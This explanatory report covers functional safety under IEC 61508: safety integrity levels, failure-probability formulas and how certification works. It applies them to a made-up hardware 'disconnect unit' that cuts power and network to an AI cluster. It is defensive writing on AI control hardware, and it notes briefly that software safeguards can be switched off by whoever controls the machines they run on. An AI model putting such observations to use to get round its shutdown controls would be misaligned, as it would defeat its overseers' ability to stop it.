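# Certification and Physical Inspection of Safety Hardware for AI Systems

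## Safety functions, safety hardware and IEC 61508

Failures in chemical plants, railways, metal presses and aircraft can kill people. Operators therefore install equipment that detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe one, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, or a brake that stops a blade when someone opens its cover. Much of this equipment is idle nearly all the time, so daily operation gives the owner little evidence that it would work when needed. To supply that evidence, independent assessors examine the design, technicians test the installed hardware at intervals, and inspectors look at it in place. Written rules specify who may restart the plant after a shutdown.

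The engineering discipline behind this practice is functional safety. Its central standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards organisation in Geneva. More recently, people concerned about AI risks have proposed hardware that would stop, disconnect or limit an AI system. It is an open question how much of the older practice could apply to such hardware, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the practice works in the industries that developed it.

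### What functional safety covers

In these standards, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so some risk may remain. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the series, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the motor's power in time provides functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but does not count as functional safety.

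The boundary of functional safety is less clear than the motor example suggests. The formal definition, in IEC's *Definitions and abbreviations* (2010), Part 4 of the standard, covers whatever depends on the correct functioning of the electronic safety systems "and other risk reduction measures". Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, finds this too broad and vague to apply easily. She defines functional safety as the safety that active systems achieve in response to hazardous situations, where electrical, electronic or programmable technology plays a part. She also includes control functions that run all the time, where safety depends on them, as in railway signalling. Her definition is easier to apply to a device that disconnects something, because such a device is active in this sense.

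### A pressure trip on a chemical reactor

For example, two liquids may react in a chemical reactor and give off heat. If the cooling fails, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. In IEC 61508, the reactor with its pipes and pumps is the *equipment under control*, the term for whatever machinery or plant poses the danger. An ordinary controller keeps the temperature and pressure near their set values, and IEC counts it as separate from the equipment. The vessel bursting is the *hazardous event*, an event that may result in harm.

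A pressure trip guards against it with a chain of three parts. The sensor, a transmitter on the vessel, turns the pressure into an electrical signal. The logic compares that signal with a fixed limit, say 10 bar, and switches off its output when the pressure passes the limit. The *final element* is the device that acts on the process, here a valve on the feed line that compressed air holds open against a spring. When the logic's output goes off, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. No fresh liquid enters and the reaction dies down. The liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting for a while, so engineers must set the limit well below the pressure at which the vessel would fail.

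A *safety function* is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified hazardous event threatens, such as closing the feed when the pressure passes 10 bar. The hardware that performs it is a safety-related system. A stuck valve can defeat the function even if the logic works perfectly. IEC includes in the system everything the action needs, from the sensor through the logic and any communication links to the final actuator, along with any critical step that a human operator takes.

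Engineers have to write the function down in a fairly rigid form before they design anything. In IEC's example, a rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose its power and the brake must engage so that the blade stops within one second. The function must reach safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades of dependability. The trigger, the action and the time limit come from a hazard analysis, which identifies what has to happen to protect the operator's hands. The grade comes from a risk assessment, which considers how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. For the reactor, the trigger, action and time limit might be written as "when the pressure exceeds 10 bar, the feed valve shall close within five seconds."

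The trip does not have to provide all of the risk reduction. A diagram in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, shows the risk of the unprotected equipment and a target level of risk. All the protective measures together have to reduce the risk from the first level to the second. On the reactor, a relief valve and a blast wall would each provide part of that reduction. A less violent reaction would lower the initial risk, and IEC treats that sort of inherent safety as more important than any added device.

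IEC defines the *safe state* almost circularly, as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC stands for equipment under control. In practice it means the condition in which the specified harm cannot occur, which for the reactor is a closed feed and a reaction that has died down. The notes to the definition add that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that in some situations a safe state lasts only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot be made safe by switching it off.

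A safe state is easier to define for ordinary machinery. Pilz, a German manufacturer of safety controls, describes the safe state of today's machine controls as the de-energised one, in which all hazardous movement has stopped. The spring on the reactor valve works on the same principle, closing the feed if the signal is lost, the air line bursts or the power is cut. Engineers call this fail-safe. The IEC accepts fail-safe designs that meet the other requirements of IEC 61508, but it did not base the standard on the fail-safe principle, presumably because so much equipment is not safe when switched off.

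### Where IEC 61508 came from and what is in it

According to Lundteigen, the logic in safety systems consisted of electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and an engineer could work out what a system would do by following the wiring. When programmable controllers arrived in industry, many automation and safety professionals doubted that they should be trusted with safety functions. Software was harder to inspect than wiring, and a fault in it could stay hidden for years until a rare operating condition triggered it. A technician could also change a program far more easily than a cabinet of relays, and might introduce a new fault in doing so. There was no accepted way to develop software for safety functions. However, programmable equipment could report its own faults, use better sensors, and handle plants too large for hard-wired logic.

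The industry responded to that dispute with IEC 61508. IEC published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and replaced it with a second in April 2010. The standard applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, whatever they protect. A company that claims to comply must satisfy the first four of its seven parts, which cover general requirements (Part 1), hardware (Part 2), software (Part 3) and definitions (Part 4). Parts 5 to 7 offer methods for choosing integrity levels, ways of calculating reliability, and an overview of techniques, but a company may use other suitable methods instead.

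Most engineers encounter IEC 61508 through a standard derived from it for their industry. Sector committees adapt its principles to their own terms, often with simpler requirements where sector practice allows. *EN 61508-4:2001* (2001), from the European standards body CENELEC, listed IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear power stations. It also named a family of European railway standards, two of which were developed from early drafts of IEC 61508 rather than the finished text. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. These sector standards usually rely on IEC 61508 itself for the detailed design of components.

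The IEC also intended IEC 61508 to be used directly where an industry has no standard of its own. There appears to be no specific standard for equipment that shuts down AI systems, so a manufacturer would have to start from the generic requirements in IEC 61508.

### The safety lifecycle

IEC 61508 governs how people work at least as much as what they build. The equipment is complex, and according to IEC, nobody can in practice determine every way such a system might fail or test everything it might do. Many dangerous failures also begin before there is any hardware to test, for example when someone specifies the wrong limit or forgets that the plant behaves differently during start-up. The standard therefore sets objectives and requirements for each phase of a safety system's *overall safety lifecycle*.

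For the reactor, the lifecycle begins with engineers describing the plant and deciding what the analysis will include. In the hazard and risk analysis, they work out what could go wrong during normal running, start-up and cleaning, and how serious it would be. They use the results to set overall safety requirements, then divide the required risk reduction between the pressure trip and the relief valve. Before detailed design begins, they also plan the installation, final validation, operation and maintenance. Planning this early helps them avoid problems such as placing a transmitter where technicians can't reach it to test it.

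Engineers next specify the trip in detail, then design and build its hardware and software, which the standard calls realisation. They install and commission the trip and validate it, which means checking that the installed system meets the safety requirements they set at the start. Years of operation, maintenance and repair follow. If the plant later switches to a faster reaction, five seconds may no longer be quick enough. The switch counts as a modification, and the engineers have to return to whichever earlier phase it affects. The last phase is decommissioning, which needs care because neighbouring equipment may still rely on the trip when it is removed.

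Throughout this process, engineers verify the output of each phase, auditors check that people follow the procedures, and independent assessors carry out a *functional safety assessment* to judge whether the system meets the standard.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current, but a third edition is close. IEC circulated a draft of Part 1, IEC's *General requirements* (2025), for a vote that ended in May 2025. The vote on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *General requirements* (2026), and the votes on Parts 2 and 3 closed the same day. The entry still lists the document as in development, and no third edition had been published by early December 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. The page is out of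 date and still lists the 2025 draft vote as upcoming, but its forecast is consistent with a final vote in November.

Most of the announced changes are refinements. Part 1 has more detailed requirements for people's competence and for how independent the checkers must be from the designers. It also requires the hazard analysis to consider deliberate interference, but leaves the defences to separate security standards. The new Part 2, IEC's *Requirements for electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), adds requirements on the automatic checks that equipment runs on itself and on common cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly separate channels. The material on semiconductors moves into a new Part 2-1. The edition also clarifies how the standard relates to AI software inside safety systems.

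### AI control hardware and the disconnect unit

*AI control hardware* means physical equipment that can stop, disconnect, limit or verify an AI system independently of the AI model. A breaker that cuts power to a data hall would qualify if its purpose were to stop the AI running there, and so would a chip that will not run without a valid licence.

AI control hardware does not include software safeguards, such as a model's trained refusals, a filter on its output, a monitoring program or a stop command to the cluster's job scheduler. These all run on the computers they are supposed to restrain, or on similar ones, and anyone who gains control of those computers may be able to switch the safeguards off. AI used for safety inside an ordinary machine is also a separate case. A saw might use a camera and a neural network to detect a hand near the blade, which makes the AI part of the safety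 system. With AI control hardware, the AI runs on the equipment under control.

The example here is a made-up device, the *disconnect unit*. Its times and failure figures are illustrative and do not come from a manufacturer's data. The equipment under control is an AI cluster, a hall of computers that trains or runs large models. A cluster fits IEC's definition of such equipment because the definition ends with "other activities". In the safe state, the cluster has no power and no external network connection.

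The unit has the same three links as the pressure trip:

- A receiver takes in two things: stop commands from authorised people, and a supervisory signal, a pulse that a control room sends every second for as long as the staff there are content for the cluster to run.
- A logic part, a small controller that shares no hardware or software with the cluster, checks the commands and times the gaps between pulses.
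- Two final elements do the disconnecting. A breaker opens the power supply, and a network relay opens the data links.

An IEC 61508 specification of the safety function might read, "When the unit receives a valid stop command, or the supervisory signal has been absent for ten seconds, the unit shall open both the breaker and the network relay within two seconds." Both must open for the function to succeed.

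The breaker has to sit between the backup supply and the computers. Data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts, so a breaker on the incoming mains would leave the cluster running on backup power. The logic part holds the breaker and the relay closed with a steady current, much as the compressed air holds the reactor valve open, so a cut wire or a failed controller disconnects the cluster. This also means an expensive stoppage every time a wire comes loose. The arrangement does not protect against a breaker whose contacts have welded together, which will stay closed even when the current stops.

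The standard's requirements for such a unit would depend partly on what is inside it. IEC relaxes some requirements for *low complexity* systems, in which engineers know exactly how each component can fail and can fully determine how the system behaves when one does. Its example is a limit switch that operates a contactor to cut the power to a motor. The breaker and a plain push-button would be close to that. A receiver that has to check whether a command is genuine needs a processor and software, so a unit that includes one would not qualify for the exemption.

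## What a safety integrity level claims

The disconnect unit's specification has a trigger, an action and a time limit, but no grade yet. IEC 61508 grades each safety function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL), which determines much of what a manufacturer has to do and prove.

### The definition and the two targets

Safety integrity is the ability of a safety system to perform its function as and when required. The 2010 edition of the standard defines a SIL as a "discrete level (one out of a possible four)" that corresponds to a range of safety integrity values, with SIL 4 the highest and SIL 1 the lowest. The OPC Foundation, a standards body for industrial automation, reprints the definition with IEC's notes. According to one note, a SIL is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component. So "the breaker is SIL 2" is strictly a mistake, because the SIL applies to the whole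 function of disconnecting the cluster.

Each level has a numerical target, and its measure depends on how often the function has to act. In *low-demand* use, the function has to respond to a real hazardous event no more than once a year on average, as with the reactor's pressure trip. The target is then an average *probability of failure on demand* (PFD). For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the target is an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). This group includes much railway signalling, and the blade guard if operators lift the cover many times a day.

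| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Rarely and frequently used functions need different measures because technicians who test a rarely used function have a good chance of finding a hidden fault before anyone needs the function. If an operator lifts the blade cover every few minutes, a fault endangers them almost immediately, so the risk depends on how often faults arise. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so at one demand a year they describe about the same accident rate. A PFD of 0.1 would mean one failure to respond every ten years, and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would mean one about every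 eleven years.

The *risk reduction factor* is the reciprocal of the PFD. A function with a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, fails on average once in 200 demands, so the accident it guards against is 200 times rarer than the demands.

### Why the scale stops at SIL 4

For a function that a single safety system performs, IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 allows no claim below a PFD of 10⁻⁵ in low-demand use or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour otherwise. A single system can contain several redundant channels, so a designer can't claim a lower figure just by adding more breakers to the same unit. IEC says these limits represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve, and accepts that simpler systems might do better.

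A failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years, would also be very hard to prove. Even a manufacturer that had never seen a dangerous failure would need roughly 1.2 billion hours of operation, summed over all its devices, to show with 70% confidence that the true rate was below that. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Reliability and Safety Analysis* that the committee's exact reasons are not public, but she thinks the difficulty of collecting such statistics was probably one of them. She also reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions rely on it.

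Equipment that fails on more than one in ten demands does not reach SIL 1, and under the standard, it does not count as providing a safety function.

A company that claims a SIL has to meet a numerical limit on random hardware failure, provide a minimum fault tolerance, and take a set of measures against systematic faults. IEC's draft of Part 2 has separate clauses for each requirement, and a good result on one does not make up for a poor result on another.

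### Random hardware failure and the PFD of one channel

Metal fatigues, contacts corrode and electronic parts degrade. A *random hardware failure* results from such degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. Across many copies of the same device, these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate.

Only some of these failures affect the PFD much. A *safe failure*, such as a burnt-out holding coil in the disconnect unit's breaker, disconnects the cluster needlessly. A *dangerous failure*, such as welded contacts, keeps the breaker from opening when needed. A dangerous failure adds very little to the PFD if an automatic check reveals it and someone repairs it within hours. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a sensor has three detected dangerous failures for every undetected one, and the detected ones raise its PFD only from 0.00438 to 0.00441. Detected failures matter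 more for equipment on the seabed, where a repair can take months. In most systems, nearly all of the PFD comes from *dangerous undetected failures*, which stay hidden until the next test or the next emergency.

The basic formula needs two quantities: λ, the rate of dangerous undetected failures, and T, the time between tests. Suppose a device works perfectly just after a test. If λ is constant, the probability that the device has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt). As long as λt stays below about 0.1, this is close to λt. The probability therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

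PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

On average, a hidden fault begins halfway between two tests and leaves the plant unprotected for half a test interval. The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, each test finds every dangerous fault, and each repair leaves the device as good as new. Part 6 of the IEC standard gives longer formulas that include detected failures and repair times. Lundteigen compared the two methods and found only small differences for ordinary repair times.

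When a function depends on several parts, it fails if any one of them fails. If the individual PFDs are small, engineers can add them to estimate the PFD of the whole function.

If the disconnect unit is tested yearly, T is 1. This example uses invented rates of dangerous undetected failure: 0.002 per year for the receiver, 0.001 for the logic and 0.01 for the breaker. Halving each rate gives PFDs of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.005, which add up to 0.0065, within the SIL 2 band. If staff needed to stop the cluster once every two years, which is a guess, the unit would fail when needed about once in 300 years.

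This sum covers only the cutting of power. A full calculation would include the network relay, which also has to open. A relay with the same failure rate as the receiver would add 0.001, and the total would still be in the SIL 2 band.

### Two channels and common causes

The breaker contributes more than three-quarters of the 0.0065, so an obvious improvement is to put a second breaker in the same supply line. Either one can then cut the power, and the function fails only if both are stuck. If the breakers fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the test interval is (λT)²/3. With λT at 0.01, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.00003, 150 times lower than that of one breaker.

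Real pairs do much worse than this, because one cause can disable both. Lundteigen's example of a *common cause failure* is a pair of shutdown valves that both fail to close because they have the same undersized actuator. Two breakers might come from the same faulty batch, sit in the same overheated cabinet, or have the same technician, who uses the wrong grease on both. The usual model assigns a fraction β of the dangerous undetected failure rate to causes that disable both channels at once. The formula for two identical channels becomes:

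PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The squared term covers independent failures. The other term treats the common cause as a single device with a failure rate of βλ. When β is 10%, the independent term is 0.000027 and the common-cause term is 0.0005, so shared causes account for about 95% of the pair's PFD.

| Part | λ per year | PFD with one breaker | PFD with two breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
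| Logic | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Breaker or breakers | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | 0.0065 | 0.0020 |

The second breaker makes the unit about three times more dependable but leaves it in the same band. More breakers would hardly help. In Lundteigen's figures for a device that fails once per million hours and is tested yearly, with β of 5%, adding a second device lowers the PFD from 0.0044 to 0.00024. A third lowers it only to 0.00022, and a fourth makes almost no difference. In the disconnect unit, the single receiver already contributes 0.001, which is all that SIL 3 allows. Duplicating the receiver and the logic as well, with the same β, would bring the total to about 0.0007 and into the SIL 3 band, again without the relay.

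Much therefore depends on β, which is hard to measure because common cause failures are rare. Typical values run from 1% to 10%. Some come from handbooks that combine expert judgement with operating records. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its values on operational experience. Others come from checklists. In one checklist, which Lundteigen adapts from the machinery standard IEC 62061, a designer scores points for measures such as routing each channel's cables separately, using different physical principles and analysing field failures. A score of 35 or less gives a β of 10%, and a score above 85 gives 1%.

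### Minimum fault tolerance

A designer with an optimistic failure rate could use the formulas above to justify a single cheap device at almost any level. IEC therefore sets a minimum *hardware fault tolerance*, the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. A single breaker has a tolerance of 0, and two breakers have a tolerance of 1 if either can cut the power alone. Lundteigen describes these limits as "brake pads" on trust in the PFD calculation.

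The minimum depends on how well engineers understand the device. Type A devices, which include most switches and valves, are simple and have known failure modes and enough failure data. Type B covers everything else, including nearly anything with a processor. The minimum also depends on the *safe failure fraction*, the share of a device's failures that are safe or are dangerous but detected. The table gives the highest SIL that a subsystem can support at fault tolerances of 0, 1 and 2.

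| Safe failure fraction | Type A: 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B: 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | none / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 99% and above | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

Suppose the breaker is type A with a safe failure fraction of 55%, and the receiver, which contains a processor, is type B with 85%. Each would then support only SIL 1 on its own, even though the PFD of 0.0065 is in the SIL 2 band. To reach SIL 2, the designer would have to add the second breaker after all, and either duplicate the receiver or improve its self-checks enough to raise its safe failure fraction to 90%.

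IEC offers another route for devices with a long record in the field. This route does not use the safe failure fraction, and it allows a single device to support SIL 2 in low-demand use. The data must come from similar devices in similar environments, and the calculation must account for uncertainty in the data. IEC does not say how much experience is enough. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate. A newly designed disconnect unit would have no such record, although its breaker might.

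### Systematic faults

A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in the design, software, installation or procedures. It recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, until someone corrects the fault. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even though nothing in it is broken.

A programmer might write the disconnect unit's timer so that it treats any electrical noise on the line as a pulse. On a noisy line, the ten seconds would never run out, so the unit would never respond to a lost signal. The 0.0065 figure does not account for this mistake. A second controller with the same program would not help, since it would make the same error at the same moment.

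IEC accepts that engineers cannot, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failure. It still lets a company treat the numerical target as achieved if the company has met all the requirements of the standard. A claim of SIL 2 is therefore partly a calculation and partly a judgement that the work was careful enough to make systematic faults negligible. IEC says its requirements on this point are based on industrial experience and judgement.

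These requirements become stricter as the level rises. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, project management and documentation of each development step are mandatory at every level, but their required effectiveness rises from low for SIL 1 and 2 to medium for SIL 3 and high for SIL 4. For software, IEC highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every level, and at SIL 3 and 4 it adds systematic checks on error-prone parts of the language. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" measure has to explain why.

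The corresponding grade for a component is its *systematic capability*, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. *SIL Part 3*, a guide by the manufacturer PR electronics, defines this as a measure of confidence, which holds only when the user follows the component's safety manual. According to IEC's summary of the changes, the third edition of the standard distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved.

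### A certified breaker in a badly designed loop

A buyer could build the disconnect unit entirely from certified parts and still have one that doesn't work. Suppose the receiver, controller and breaker are all certified for use up to SIL 2 or higher, but an electrician fits the breaker on the incoming mains, upstream of the batteries and generators. When a stop command arrives, every part works as certified and the breaker opens within two seconds, but the cluster keeps running on backup power. The calculated PFD is still 0.0065, although the real probability of failure is close to 1.

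The certificates in this example are all correct. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, by the automation equipment maker Omron, explains that a "SIL 2" component can support safety functions up to SIL 2 but is not sufficient in itself to achieve that level. It also warns that a design made only of suitably rated parts may not comply, for example if a part is installed incorrectly.

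Even perfectly installed parts can form a safety function with a lower SIL than their own. Three parts with a PFD of 0.004 each are all within the SIL 2 band, but together they come to 0.012, which is only SIL 1. *SIL level assessment of Safety Instrumented Functions (SIF)* (Iddir, 2014) states that the SIL of a function does not follow from the SILs of its components. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, also says that someone has to analyse the complete loop before determining its SIL. IEC's 2025 draft lets manufacturers apply the standard to parts of a safety function, but it does not give a part a final SIL.

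Sales material often uses the term SIL more loosely. *New calculation requirements*, an article from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, criticizes some suppliers for using the SIL as a selling point for individual equipment. A component certificate can still be very useful to the loop's designer, who needs the failure rates, safe failure fraction and conditions of use.

### How far the figures can be trusted

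The most serious criticism of SIL figures concerns the failure rates behind them. Lundteigen compares two published rates of dangerous undetected failure for pressure transmitters. The manufacturer of one widely used model gives 0.032 to 0.041 per million hours. The PDS data handbook, which draws on petroleum companies' operating experience, gives 2.0 for an average transmitter, about 50 to 60 times as much. With yearly tests, the manufacturer's rate gives a PFD of less than 0.0002, well inside the SIL 3 band, while the handbook's rate gives 0.0088, near the bottom of SIL 2.

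Lundteigen replies that the two figures measure different things. Manufacturers often leave out failures that come from installation and use, and they hear little from customers after the guarantee expires. She considers manufacturers' rates suitable for comparing products and the handbook rates better for predicting what will happen in a plant. But the field records behind the handbook rates include many failures with systematic causes that nobody fully corrected, and Lundteigen expects these to be the largest contributor. In practice, then, the "random" failure rate includes a good deal of human error, which makes it more realistic but blurs the distinction between random and systematic failure on which the standard depends.

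To keep estimates from thin data cautious, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires users to take the failure rate from an upper confidence limit of at least 70%, not from the average. In one of Lundteigen's examples, 35 valves have a single dangerous undetected failure in three years. The average rate is 1.1 per million hours, and the upper end of a 70% confidence interval is 3.7. She thinks the higher figure is too cautious for such a small sample and prefers to use the limit with larger, pooled datasets. Her alternative is a Bayesian update, which combines the new observation with an earlier estimate of 2.0 and gives 1.7.

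Another objection is that a constant failure rate suits electronics better than valves and breakers, which wear out. The usual answer is to treat the rate as constant over a few years, recalculate it from new records, and replace the device before wear becomes the main cause of failure.

Critics also see false precision in a result such as 0.0065, because the inputs may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Lundteigen suggests that the tenfold width of the bands allows for some of this uncertainty. This defence is reasonable for a result in the middle of a band but weaker near an edge. If the disconnect unit's breaker failed three times as often as assumed, the single-breaker version would have a PFD of 0.0165 and drop to SIL 1. The PFD of the two-breaker version would rise only to about 0.003, which is still within SIL 2. The second breaker did not change the grade on the original figures,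 so its main value may be protection against a wrong failure rate.

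## Who certifies safety hardware

A buyer of the disconnect unit can't easily check the failure rates behind its SIL or read its controller's source code. Most buyers rely on someone else to examine the product. People in the industry call the result certification, but they use the word for at least four things:

- A *manufacturer's declaration* is the maker's own statement that the product meets a standard. Nobody outside the company need have looked at it.
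- A *functional safety assessment* is the independent judgement that IEC 61508 requires. The assessors recommend acceptance, acceptance with conditions or rejection, and they may work for the same company as the designers.
- A *product certificate* comes from a certification body, an organisation that examines products for a fee and attests that they conform to a standard. IEC 61508 does not require one.
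- *Legal approval* comes from a regulator or from a body that a government has designated. Where the law demands it, nobody may sell the product or run the plant without it.

The IEC does not issue these certificates. It states in the foreword to its 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 that it does not attest conformity and is not responsible for the services of certification bodies. The standard has no rules about certificates. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), anyone can issue a certificate in any form, and it may cover only a few clauses that the manufacturer and the certifier have agreed on. The standard does require a *safety manual*, which gives a component's failure data and conditions of use, so a component with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply.

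### What the standard asks of assessors

A functional safety assessment goes further than validation. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that assessors also have to judge whether the written requirements are complete and sufficient. Suppose the disconnect unit's specification required only a breaker that opens within two seconds, and an electrician fitted it upstream of the batteries. The unit would pass validation even though the batteries could still power the cluster after the breaker opened. A competent assessor should check whether the cluster has other power sources.

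The process-industry standard IEC 61511 sets five lifecycle stages for functional safety assessments, some of them after the plant has started running. According to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, at least one assessment has to come before start-up, and the plant's owner stays responsible even after hiring someone else to do it. The two main machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, do not explicitly require an assessment.

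IEC 61508 requires more distance between assessor and designer as the SIL rises. Yokogawa gives the minimum levels from the 2010 edition:

| Required SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor | Preferable, depending on circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | – |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | – |

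An independent person may work in the same department as the designers but must have no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. At SIL 2 and 3, the choice between the two levels of independence depends partly on how complex and novel the design is. The disconnect unit is a new kind of product, so at SIL 2 its maker should probably use a separate department.

Even at SIL 4, the assessor need not come from another company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reprints guidance from the IEC, says that a company's own unit can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small firm may have to look outside the company for even one independent person.

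The testing company Intertek argues that these rules guard against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error. Its *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies discover that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 does not satisfy SIL 3 only after the assessors are already working inside the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in the problem, but its account is plausible.

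The 2010 table applies only to the assessment. The 2025 draft of the third edition adds an Annex B with separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment together. The annex is normative, so a company that claims to comply has to follow it. A manufacturer whose designers check one another's work informally may have to reorganise its product testing as well as its assessments.

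According to the certification company exida, IEC 61508 also requires evidence that assessors are competent, but it does not require them to be accredited, which means formally recognized by a national body. Exida says most buyers of certified equipment insist on an accredited certifier anyway.

### The certifiers and their accreditors

Functional safety certification began in Germany in the late 1980s, before IEC 61508 existed. The first certifiers were private companies known as TÜV, short for a German phrase meaning roughly "technical inspection association", and they later worked to the German standard VDE 0801. After several mergers, the main TÜV companies doing this work are TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Nord. exida, which employs several former TÜV engineers, set up its own IEC 61508 programme in 2005 and had completed more than 600 product certifications by June 2017. UL Solutions,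 an American company best known for its electrical safety mark, also certifies functional safety, as do Intertek, SGS and CSA Group.

Three companies, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and exida, did the majority of SIL certifications as of July 2022, according to Andrew Nack, who spoke for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association. He was addressing a subcommittee of advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and his remarks appear in the uncorrected transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2022).

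Accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany, ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, supervise the certifiers. They assess them against ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products. Its requirements are mostly about how a certifier runs itself. *Comparison of an ISO 17065 Accreditation to a Commercial Grade Dedication* goes through them clause by clause and compares the standard with the nuclear industry's own supplier audits. A certifier must identify and manage risks to its impartiality, explain on request how it makes its money, keep enough funds to cover its liabilities, and handle complaints. It must also turn down work it isn't competent to do. If it has never handled a product of that type, it must recognise this and make sure it has the necessary skills before proceeding. This rule would probably apply to any certifier asked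 to certify the disconnect unit.

Nack described how ANAB supervises exida. ANAB conducts some kind of review every year and renews the accreditation every two years. Its auditors sign non-disclosure agreements so they can examine real product files as well as procedures, and they return the next year to check whether exida has resolved any open items. The national accreditation bodies also review one another.

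Accreditation covers a certifier's process, but exida says that some accredited certifiers step outside that process for particular jobs and are then not allowed to put the accreditation body's logo on the certificate. A buyer should check for the logo on the certificate itself. The 61508 Association adds that many unaccredited certificates are good and some accredited ones are not, because accreditation audits are occasional and look only at samples. I expect accreditation to matter most to a buyer who has no other way to judge the certifier.

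### One certification from start to finish

To get the disconnect unit certified for use in functions up to SIL 2, its manufacturer first signs a contract with a certifier. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the contract must require the manufacturer to keep later production up to the certified standard, record complaints, and report without delay any change that could affect conformity. The manufacturer must also stop advertising the certificate once it lapses.

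The technical work usually starts with a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis*. Engineers work out how each of the unit's components could fail, what the unit would then do, and whether its automatic checks would detect the failure. A burnt-out holding coil in the breaker counts as a safe failure. A transistor that sticks on and keeps the coil energised counts as a dangerous one, and it goes undetected unless the controller monitors the current. Adding up the components' failure rates gives the dangerous undetected failure rate and the safe failure fraction from the previous section.

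Component failure rates come from databases. exida says its mechanical database draws on nearly 300 field studies and more than 160 billion hours of operation. It does not rely on manufacturers' warranty returns alone because they make products look too reliable, a criticism Lundteigen also makes. Most components in these databases have no certificates, and The 61508 Association observes that every certification starts somewhere from uncertified parts.

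Engineers test the product to check whether the analysis was right. In *fault injection*, they cause faults on purpose and watch what the product does. They might short that transistor, corrupt the controller's memory, or feed electrical noise into the supervisory line. The noise test would expose the faulty timer described earlier.

The assessors also examine how the company developed the unit, because no failure database covers systematic faults. They read the specification, design reviews and test records, and check how the company controls changes to the software. exida collects the results in a *safety case*, which lists every requirement with the argument and evidence that the product meets it. A complete list makes it harder to skip a requirement. exida says few other certifiers prepare a safety case, though it is describing its competitors.

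If the assessors find problems, they tell the manufacturer, which can correct them and have the evaluation repeated. People who took no part in the evaluation must then review the results and decide whether to certify the hardware. At exida, nobody who worked on a project as a consultant may assess it.

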